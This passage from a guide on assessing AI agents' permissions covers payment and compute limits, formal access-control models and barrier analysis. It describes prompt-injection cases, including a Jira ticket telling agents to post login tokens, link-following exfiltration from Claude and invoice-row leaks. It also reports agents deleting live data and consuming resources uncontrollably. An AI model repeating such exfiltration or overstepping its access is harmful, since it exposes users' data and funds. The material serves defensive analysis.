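The inventory should list the balance the agent can draw on, including any overdraft or credit, the cap on each payment and the cap on each day's total. With only a cap of $1,000 per payment, an agent that can make 500 payments in an hour could spend $500,000 in that hour. With a daily cap, the total loss still depends on how many days would pass before someone noticed.

The analyst also has to check what each cap applies to. According to its documentation, the payment service Dakota caps both payments to each payee and the agent's total payments, by amount and by number within a period. If an agent may pay each of 50 suppliers $1,000 a day, it can spend $50,000 a day, and adding a supplier raises that total to $51,000 even if no cap changes. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list. It also reports how much of each budget remains,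 because an agent that knows only the cap may schedule a payment that fails on its due date.

Payment companies are developing ways to write such limits into the authorisation itself. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that existing payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a trusted site. When an agent pays, the seller and the bank need other evidence that the customer agreed. AP2 provides that evidence as a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

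A customer who will be present can approve the final purchase directly. For purchases in the customer's absence, AP2 uses an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and a "closed" one for the particular purchase:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, for example to buy a certain pair of shoes for less than $100.
2. A separate program without a language model shows the draft to the customer, who approves and signs it. The mandate names the agent's public key, so someone who copies it cannot use it without the matching private key.
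3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the seller signs the details, and the agent signs a closed mandate for that purchase.
4. The company that holds the customer's payment details compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one. If they match, it issues a payment token for the purchase.
5. The seller makes its own check of the goods and the order before taking payment.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a mandate can limit the payees, the card or account, the range of amounts, the total budget and repeated use. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. In the documentation's sample purchase of $199 trainers, an open mandate lasts one hour. Such a mandate fills in most of the inventory's fields for a payment, but it does not establish whether the customer can get the money back. The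 signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

The analyst must also find out who enforces each limit. A program can check the amount of a payment from that payment alone, but to check a total budget it needs a record of earlier payments. Farigate, whose software checks agents' payments, states that it records AP2's budget and repeat-use limits but does not yet enforce them. AP2 also prohibits the agent from presenting another open mandate until a seller or payment company has rejected the last one. This rule is a weak safeguard by itself because it relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The inventory should record a budget as a limit only if some program other than the agent will refuse any payment that exceeds it.

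AP2 does not yet suit every business. According to its documentation, it starts with card payments and leaves real-time bank transfers for future work. Its specification does not cover how one agent passes mandates to another. Standards work on AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, but other groups are working on the same problem. Adams (2026) reported in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that about two dozen companies had joined to standardise authorisation. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for sellers, banks and card networks to see what a customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises sellers not to wait for a single winner. For now, an analyst has to read each payment service's limits separately.

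### Compute

Compute includes processors, storage and paid use of AI models. Cloud companies usually charge for machines by time and for models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The relevant measures are how many machines or agents can run at once, how many tokens they can use per minute, and how much they may cost in a month.

A quota is a supplier's limit on how much an account can use at once or in a given period. It limits the rate of spending but not necessarily the total. If a quota allows 20 machines at $2 an hour each, an agent that starts all 20 and leaves them running will spend $960 a day, or $28,800 in 30 days. The inventory should therefore list the quota and any spending limit, and record whether the agent can ask the supplier to raise either one.

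A key to a paid AI model gives its holder compute that someone else pays for. In October 2026 attackers broke into the systems of Railway, a cloud hosting firm. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that they obtained secret settings from no more than about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Unauthorised AI use with the stolen keys came to roughly $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*. The thieves were people, not customers' agents, but an agent that finds such a key could run up charges in the same way. A record that lists the key only as "access to a language model" leaves out the spending it allows.

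Agents can also use too much compute without stealing it. Information Age describes a study in which researchers from several American universities gave agents access to files, email and other accounts, and observed "uncontrolled resource consumption" among other failures.

The inventory should list the power to start machines or other agents separately because it can multiply the other kinds of access. If each agent may spend $500 a day and one agent can start 19 more with the same allowance, the group can spend $10,000 a day. If the cap applies to their shared bank account instead, the total stays at $500. Limits on sending email or calling a tool work the same way. Each new machine may also have its own credentials, which an administrator would have to find and cancel separately.

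New machines and agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. So can scheduled jobs, which Pirch and colleagues include among the standard parts of OpenClaw-style agents. The lifetime field should state whether stopping the first agent also stops everything it started. If it doesn't, the access ends only when someone has found and stopped all of them.

### The invoice agent's inventory

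A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in a shared mailbox, compares them with the supplier files, records them in the ledger, sends emails about any problems, and pays from an account that holds $400,000. The agent's key to the account lasts 90 days and has no payment cap.

| Resource | Operation | Limit | Lifetime | Holder | Undo | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
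| Shared mailbox | Read | All messages | No expiry | Agent and accounts staff | Nobody can recall leaked messages | Messages may contain passwords or links for resetting them |
| Supplier files | Read | All suppliers | No expiry | Agent and accounts staff | Nobody can recall leaked details | Staff may save other files in the same place |
| Ledger | Write | No limit on entries | No expiry | Agent and accounts staff | Staff can correct an entry if they notice it | An administrator could widen the agent's role |
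| Email | Send | Any recipient, any number | No expiry | Agent and accounts staff | No | The agent could ask colleagues for more access |
| Payment account | Pay | The $400,000 balance; no cap per payment or per day | 90 days | Agent | Only if the bank or the payee returns the money | The company may add money or renew the key |
| Machines and other agents | None | None | None | None | Not applicable | An administrator could add a shell or a cloud account |

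The largest possible payment is the whole balance, even if the company has never received an invoice for more than a few thousand dollars. The $400,000 is only the balance on the day of the inventory, so the agent could eventually pay out more if the company adds money to the account during the 90 days.

Read-only access to the mailbox may let the agent get into any account registered to that address. Many services let a user choose a new password by following an emailed link, so the agent could do the same if it can open the link. The analyst should identify those accounts and add them to the table. Outsiders can also send messages to the mailbox, which is more serious if the agent can pay them.

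The last row records that the agent has no shell and cannot start machines or other agents. A row that lists no access is worth keeping because it shows that the analyst checked, and because a developer who later gives the agent a shell will have to update the row.

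## Working out what the permissions allow in combination

A hypothetical company has one agent that approves requests for access and another that writes reports. Neither can read the payroll file. An analyst who checks the approving agent's inventory line by line finds nothing confidential and may rate the agent harmless. But someone could use an email to trick that agent into approving a request from the reporting agent, which could then read the payroll file. If the reports go into a folder the approving agent can open, that agent could see the payroll figures too.

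Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this power over someone else's access "gatekeeping" and points out that ordinary permission reviews can miss it. A single agent can also combine its own permissions. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each step passes its permission check, but the result is a leak, which they call "permission laundering". *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) likewise notes that the total effect of a sequence of authorised calls can exceed what any one policy was meant to grant.

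Some permissions let their holder remove the limits on those same permissions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let anyone with the right to run commands also change the approval rules for those commands.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often skills that look harmless on their own become risky together. They downloaded 1,520 skills from the online marketplace ClawHub and used a program to record which of eight kinds of access each skill involved, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of access, including reading files and sending data over a network. On their own, 651 of the skills matched none of the ten. In 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, the two together completed a forbidden combination.

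Most of these matches were false alarms, because the program searched for telltale words and code and could not determine what a skill was for. A person reviewed a sample of 200 matches with help from two AI models, and Wang and colleagues estimate from this that 18.2% of all the matches were real risks. That is about 14,400 risks, though some pairs account for more than one, and a scanner that inspects one skill at a time would miss them all.

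Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on such a combination. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 requested the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a further test with the same request, models complied most often when they had no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether the agent uses that access.

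### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine, for every permission system, whether an agent could ever obtain a given right.

An access matrix is a table of permissions, with a row for each person or program that can act and a column for each thing they can act on. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that did not already contain it.

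Whether a right can leak depends on the commands as well as on the current table. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives the example of Alice, who owns a file but has no right to read it. Only one command grants the right to read, and whoever uses it must already have that right. Nobody does, so no sequence of commands will let anyone read the file. If a programmer added a command that let owners give themselves the right to read, Alice could read the file, even though the initial table is the same.

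The 1976 proof relies on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that a permission system can imitate any such machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, meaning a row in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one along.
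2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, which belongs to the subject at the machine's present position.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine runs past the last subject, the command creates another.
4. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

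An algorithm that could always tell whether a right will leak could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question can be undecidable even for a single permission system, so writing a separate algorithm for each system would not solve the problem.

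An analyst may still be able to prove that a particular arrangement is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming language grammars. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but a designer can write a grammar and prove that it is unambiguous.

They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. If a system has no commands for creating anything, the matrix has a limited number of possible states and the question becomes decidable, but the time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the paper, one in the analysis of single-change systems, but the main result stands.

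Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting reliable subjects, the people the company trusts, from the matrix before testing whether a right can leak, because it obviously can if an administrator is able to grant it. With AI agents, an analyst should be slow to call anyone reliable. An administrator who reads an agent's messages might grant what the agent asks for, so that administrator should stay in the matrix.

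### A simpler system that an analyst can check

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this result. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presented a test for a system of this kind. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

The model is a diagram in which arrows labelled with rights connect people, programs and files. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing it:

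- **Take:** a program with a "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- **Grant:** a program with a "grant" right over something can give it any right that the program itself holds.
- **Create:** a program can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up its own rights.

Rights can travel against the direction of the arrows. Suppose agent A has a grant right over agent C, and C can read a file. The grant right only lets A give rights to C, but A can also get C's right to read the file if both agents cooperate. A creates a container, keeps take and grant rights over it, and gives C a grant right over it. C then puts its right to read the file into the container, and A takes that right out. In practice, the container could be a shared folder where C saves a password.

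When everything in the diagram can act, a program can therefore obtain a right if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to someone who holds that right. Files and other passive things complicate this test but don't make it slower.

Snyder also worked out when a program can steal a right, that is, obtain it without any of the original holders granting it. This is possible only if the program can get a take right over one of those holders. The holder may still help by mistake, for example by granting some other right. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of participants who must act for a right to spread. An analyst could use that number to decide what to fix first, since an attacker can probably compromise one agent more easily than four.

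An analyst who has a say in the design should therefore ask for a permission system simple enough to check. The simplest such system lets no agent create, take or grant rights, so each agent's rights stay the same until an administrator changes them. Simple written policies also help. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explains that an analysis tool for Cedar, a language for writing access policies, can find rules that conflict or have no effect, but the software released with the paper does not run that analysis.

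The take-grant model is too simple for many companies because a program with a grant right can pass on every right it holds. These tests also track rights but not the information those rights give access to. An agent that is allowed to read a file and send email can email the contents to someone without passing on any right to the file.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for leaks of this kind. Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

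- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

If an agent can read untrusted content, an attacker can instruct it through prompt injection. If the agent can also access private data and communicate externally, the attacker can make it send them that data. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three permissions.

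Users can assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, but a single tool can also provide all three parts. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues that anyone can file, access private projects, and publish proposed changes containing information from those projects.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes an attack that worked through Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A company had set up Jira to import support requests from the public. An attacker sent in a request that told any agent reading it to look for text beginning with "eyj", as a common type of login token does. The agent was to post what it found as a comment, which the public could read.

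The rule is harder to apply than to remember, because an analyst can overlook a way for the agent to send data out. For example, an agent that loads an image from an attacker's website can put stolen data in the image's web address, and the attacker can then read it in the server's logs.

*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of Willison's writing, includes a subtler case from July 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses from the user or search results, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The same method revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

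Willison still considers external communication the easiest of the three to cut without making an agent much less useful. Another option is to divide the work. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests having a programming agent write a research plan, a separate session with web access but no private data carry it out, and the original agent use the results. A person reads the notes at each handover. Without that check, an instruction planted on a web page could reach the original agent in the research notes.

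The trifecta is a warning about what a successful attack could do, but it gives little indication of how often attacks succeed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts worked against three of its newest models running in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Data can also leak without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* points out that an agent with all three kinds of access can cause harm simply by carrying out its task.

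### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it would not warn an analyst about an agent that a stranger could trick into deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm by broadening two of the three conditions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

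- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. Removing any one property would stop a spam message from making Email-Bot leak the inbox, but the user would lose something different in each case.

| Properties that remain | How Email-Bot could work |
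|---|---|
| B and C | It reads messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

An agent that needs all three properties at once should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent, because if the agent could communicate again, it would have an attacker's text and the company's data in the same prompt, with a way to send the data out.

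In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised Meta's "rule of two" for covering the changes an agent can make as well as the data it can leak. He soon updated the piece with an objection. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as safe, but an agent that can do both may do harm without any private data. Willison conceded that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

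*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt injection can do real harm only if it sends private data to an unauthorised destination or lets untrusted content trigger a power the agent was not meant to have. This division is useful because it shows why both leaks and actions need watching, but it is too narrow. An attacker may also misuse a power the agent needs for its job, such as paying invoices.

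Meta does not claim that an agent with only two of the properties is always safe. The rule does not address agents that make mistakes or have excessive permissions, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta therefore recommends using the rule alongside least privilege.

### Parisel's least autonomy model

Both rules apply to one agent at a time, so the approving agent and the reporting agent could each pass. Parisel's model also accounts for agents' influence on one another. It starts by arranging the company's resources as a tree, with the whole company as the root at depth 0. In Parisel's invented example, divisions are at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and teams at depth 3, with individual resources below them.

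To score two actions, the analyst finds the lowest part of the tree that contains both of their resources. If its depth is D, the distance between the actions is 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>. The analyst multiplies this by a number from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are, using the higher number if their sensitivity differs. Parisel assigns 1 to an ordinary resource, 1.75 to one where an agent's access threatens either confidentiality or integrity (the correctness of the data), and 2 to one where it threatens both.

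| Lowest part of the tree that contains both | Depth D | Distance | Score with a multiplier of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| A division, such as Operations | 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| A department, such as Finance | 2 | 1/32 | About 0.055 |
| A team, such as Controls | 3 | 1/128 | About 0.014 |

Each extra level divides the distance by four, but the multiplier can at most double the score, so position in the tree always outweighs sensitivity. For example, two highly sensitive resources in one division score at most 0.25, while two ordinary resources in different divisions score 0.5.

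The analyst then draws an influence graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first could influence the second. An arrow requires that the agents can exchange messages or that one can write something the other reads. Their permissions must also be far enough apart. For contact through a shared resource, the analyst scores each of the first agent's write actions against each of the second agent's read actions, and draws the arrow if the highest score reaches a threshold the company chooses.

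In one of Parisel's cases, an agent can write to the wire transfer system and to a queue of signing approvals. A second agent reads that queue and a manifest, which lists the contents of a software release. Wire transfers belong to Finance and the manifest to Engineering, two departments of the Operations division, so the score is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. Parisel sets the threshold at exactly that value, so the model draws the arrow.

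An approval in the queue can also give access to the manifest. In the model, collusion is possible when one agent can both influence another and approve its access. Neither agent needs to intend harm, since an attacker might control one of them or a developer might have connected them badly. Checking each agent's reach separately would not have revealed the problem, because both stay below the 0.5 limit that Parisel sets for a single agent.

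The model also identifies the reverse case, in which an agent requesting access can influence the agent that decides whether to grant it. In Parisel's example, the requesting agent writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads. A company satisfies "least autonomy" if it has no such cases, has authorised every arrow, and keeps each agent's permissions, plus those of any agents it can influence, within the limit.

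Parisel acknowledges that the score measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure, not how bad the damage could be. The combination of reading a database and deleting it scores zero because both actions concern the same resource. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity but leave out financial loss, physical safety and whether a service keeps running. The model also does not account for the order of events, so it may report a route that no agent could use in practice.

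The results depend heavily on the company's choices. If Parisel had set the threshold at 0.22 instead of 0.21875, three of the four arrows in the example would disappear, along with both findings of collusion. Redrawing the tree so that Finance and Engineering were separate divisions would raise the score between them to 0.875, even though no agent's permissions would change. Parisel reports no trial in a real company and leaves testing the method's accuracy to future work. The method is better suited to finding connections that deserve a closer look than to deciding which agents are safe.

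### The invoice agent's dangerous combination

The hypothetical invoice agent from the inventory reads a shared mailbox and pays suppliers. It works alone, so the analyst can start with combinations of its own permissions.

| Combination | What could happen | Does the trifecta cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, supplier files and email | An outsider's message makes the agent send out suppliers' bank details | Yes |
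| Mailbox and email | An attacker requests a new password for one of the company's accounts, and the agent forwards the emailed link | Yes |
| Mailbox and payment account | A false invoice makes the agent pay a fraudster | No |
| Ledger and payment account | The agent pays the wrong amount and records it as correct, so nobody notices | No |

The mailbox and the payment account are the most dangerous combination. Because outsiders can write to the mailbox and the agent's payments have no cap, one convincing email could cost the company the whole $400,000 balance. A fraudster might invent a supplier, or write in a real supplier's name to announce a new bank account. Without access to the payment account, the agent could only make a false entry in the ledger or write a misleading email, and an outsider would have no direct way to ask for the money if the agent had no mailbox.

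Under the Rule of Two, the agent needs supervision because it has all three properties. But the company could increase the risk if it tried to comply by removing private data. Suppose it blocked access to the supplier files and restricted the mailbox to new invoices. An analyst who thought property B covered only private data might then approve the agent, although the property also covers sensitive systems, and a payment account is surely one. The agent could still pay a false invoice, and it could no longer compare the invoice's bank details with those in the supplier files.

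Parisel's score would not show the danger either. If the mailbox and the payment account both belong to the accounts department, at depth 2, their highest possible score is 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. That is far below Parisel's example limit of 0.5 for one agent, and the score would be the same whether the account held $400 or $400,000.

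## Choosing barriers and estimating the loss they leave

The hypothetical invoice agent needs both its mailbox and its payment account. That combination is dangerous, but the company can't remove either one without giving up most of the agent's work. It can still put barriers between the agent and the money. Haddon's ten strategies are a good checklist for finding these barriers because they range from removing the hazard to repairing the damage. Runyan and Baker value the list because it makes people consider options they might otherwise dismiss, such as not manufacturing a dangerous product.

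### Haddon's ten strategies applied to agents

The strategies below follow the order in *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017), an article in a journal of military medicine. Most of the physical examples come from Baker and Haddon.

| Strategy | Physical example | Version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard | Don't make gunpowder | Never issue the credential |
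| 2. Reduce its amount | Build slower cars | Cap each payment and keep less money in the account |
| 3. Prevent its release | Fit a safety catch to a gun | Hold each payment until a person approves it |
| 4. Change the rate or spread of its release | Make cloth that burns slowly | Cap each day's payments and delay deletions |
| 5. Separate it from the target in space or time | Hang power lines out of reach | Let the agent work on a test copy |
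| 6. Put an obstacle between them | Build guardrails beside a road | Run the agent in a sandbox |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Use signposts that give way when a car hits them | Replace permanent deletion with archiving |
| 8. Make the target more resistant | Treat osteoporosis | Set the live database to refuse deletions |
| 9. Counter the damage | Send an ambulance quickly | Alert staff, cancel the key and ask the bank to stop the payment |
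| 10. Repair the damage | Rehabilitate the patient | Restore a backup and correct the ledger |

The first strategy would have saved PocketOS's database, because the company never needed a token with power over storage.

Some of the strategies don't translate well to AI agents. The fourth strategy protects people because the body can absorb a little heat or force at a time without injury. But a company that loses $100 a day for 100 days still loses $10,000, so slowing an agent's payments helps only if someone notices the loss and stops it. Slowing an agent does even less to protect secrets, since one short message can leak a password.

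The fifth strategy is hard to apply because software has no physical distance. A test copy of a database is separate from the live one only if the agent has no credential or network route to the live one. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live data.

The eighth strategy also fits poorly, because nobody can toughen a record the way a doctor can strengthen bone. A database that blocks deletions is applying another permission check. But that check covers every agent and program that connects to the database, including any the analyst has missed.

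The tenth strategy often works better on data than on people. An administrator can restore a deleted file exactly as it was from a backup, provided the agent could not delete the backup too, but a backup cannot reverse a leak.

### Ranking the options

Safety professionals often use the five-level hierarchy of hazard controls to choose among such options. They start at the first level and move down only when they have to.

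1. **Elimination** removes the hazard. Staff make the payments, and the agent only prepares them.
2. **Substitution** replaces the hazard with a smaller one. The agent gets a tool that can pay only existing suppliers, in place of a key to the whole account.
3. **Engineering controls** isolate people from the hazard. The bank refuses payments above a cap.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work. A clerk reviews each new payee.
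5. **Personal protective equipment** shields the person at risk, as a helmet does. Agents have no close equivalent, but a customer who uses a different password on every site has some protection if an agent leaks one of them.

The hierarchy largely agrees with Haddon's preference for passive measures, since its last two levels always depend on what people do. But Haddon's distinction is easier to apply to software. A developer might class an approval prompt as an engineering control because it is part of the program, but the prompt offers no protection unless someone reads it.

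The hierarchy also leaves out recovery. It covers ways to keep people from being exposed to a hazard, while Haddon's list also includes rescue and repair. An analyst who used only the hierarchy could forget backups, which are often the cheapest protection against a mistaken deletion.

Baker and Haddon warned against choosing measures by which causes matter most. A payment cap, for example, limits the loss from a false invoice, a misread number or a software fault. Even if misread numbers caused most of the wrong payments, a lower cap might save more money than a model that reads better. Baker and Haddon also rejected the idea that a measure is worth its cost if it saves one life, because the same money might save several lives elsewhere.

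### Drawing the barriers

To draw a barrier analysis, the analyst writes the hazard on the left of a page, the target on the right, and the barriers between them in the order a harmful action would meet them. Each route gets its own line. For the invoice agent, one line runs from the payment key to the company's money. When the analyst made the inventory, the only barrier on that line was the chance that the bank or the payee would return a payment. Another line runs from the supplier files, through the email tool, to the suppliers' bank details.

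*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bow-tie diagram as a fault tree and an event tree joined at a "critical event". Analysts use the fault tree to work backwards from the event to the failures that could cause it, and the event tree to work forwards to its consequences, with a branch at each safety measure for success or failure. The drawing resembles a bow tie because the causes fan out to the left of the event and the consequences to the right.

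The analyst can draw one in five steps:

1. Choose the critical event, which should be the moment of losing control and not the final harm. For the invoice agent, it is sending a payment that the company does not owe.
2. List the causes on the left.
3. Mark the preventive barriers on the lines that lead from the causes to the event.
4. List the consequences on the right, and mark the protective barriers on the lines that lead to them.
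5. Note beside each barrier what it needs in order to work.

The table gives part of a bow-tie for the invoice agent, with barriers the company might add.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier | What the barrier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A fraudster writes in a real supplier's name | A program compares the bank details with the supplier files | Correct supplier files |
| Left | A fraudster invents a supplier | The payment tool accepts only payees in the supplier files | Correct supplier files |
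| Left | The agent misreads an amount | A second program reads the total and compares the two | A program that does not make the same mistake |
| Right | The agent empties the account | The bank caps each day's payments | A cap that the agent cannot change |
| Right | Wrong payments continue unnoticed | A clerk compares the bank statement with the original invoices | The clerk's time and attention |
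| Right | The fraudster keeps the money | The company asks the bank to recall the payment | Speed and the bank's cooperation |

The agent writes the ledger, so the clerk does not rely on it. The last column also shows that two of the preventive barriers depend on the supplier files, so a false entry there would defeat both.

### What developers use in practice

A company that builds an agent with standard software may have to add most of the barriers itself. In the documentation for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, Microsoft explains that it does not limit the length of inputs and outputs or the rate of requests, because it doesn't know what is reasonable for each customer.

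By default, an agent built with the toolkit also runs its tools without asking the user. Microsoft suggests deciding which tools need approval by considering four things: whether the tool has side effects such as purchases, whether it handles sensitive data, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and how much it affects at once. The invoice agent's payment tool would need approval on the first three grounds alone.

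The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work similarly. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, expects model developers to keep improving their defences against prompt injection. It expects the companies that offer agents to users to isolate the agents, limit their access and watch for unusual behaviour. It also recommends enforcing fixed limits on tools outside the agent's reasoning, so that text in the prompt cannot override them.

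For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on reducing the risks of AI agents. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

| Control | Developers who described it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on whether the agent completed its actions correctly | 14 |
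| Ordinary software practices, such as backups, monitoring and testing | 14 |
| Filtering of the data that enters or leaves the agent | 11 |
| Control over which data and tools the agent can access | 9 |
| Narrower tools, or actions that someone can undo | 8 |
| Human approval or revision of the agent's actions | 7 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

These counts come from one company and mostly concern one risk per developer, so they don't measure how common each control is in the industry. Still, these developers used controls from both sides of the bow-tie. One team, for example, made everything its agent did reversible, although developers also pointed out that some actions can't be reversed.

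Many of the checks use another AI model, and 17 developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent. One called such a check "another point of failure". Thirteen complained that mature controls for agents did not exist yet. Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work as an obstacle, and 12 mentioned a loss of performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

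### Human approval as a barrier

Human approval can stop a payment that every rule allows. A clerk may know that a supplier closed last month, or that the company never ordered the goods. Approval is also useful when nobody can undo an action, because it comes beforehand. But the person approving the action has to understand what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

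*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. Planted instructions make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

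Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
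| The same information, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays may be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because they rarely see a dangerous request and may stop expecting one.

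Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence from a setting where danger is rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who did not know what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

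Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with its own classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with code they could lose. But refusals fell during a session, as they would if approval fatigue were setting in.

People also find ways to avoid the prompts, as most drivers did with the seat belt buzzers that Baker and Haddon described. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files.

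A developer might try to reduce the number of prompts by learning from a user's past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or time pressure. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action.

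*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that letting users write their own rules in advance did not solve the problem of agent overreach. In the experiment, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

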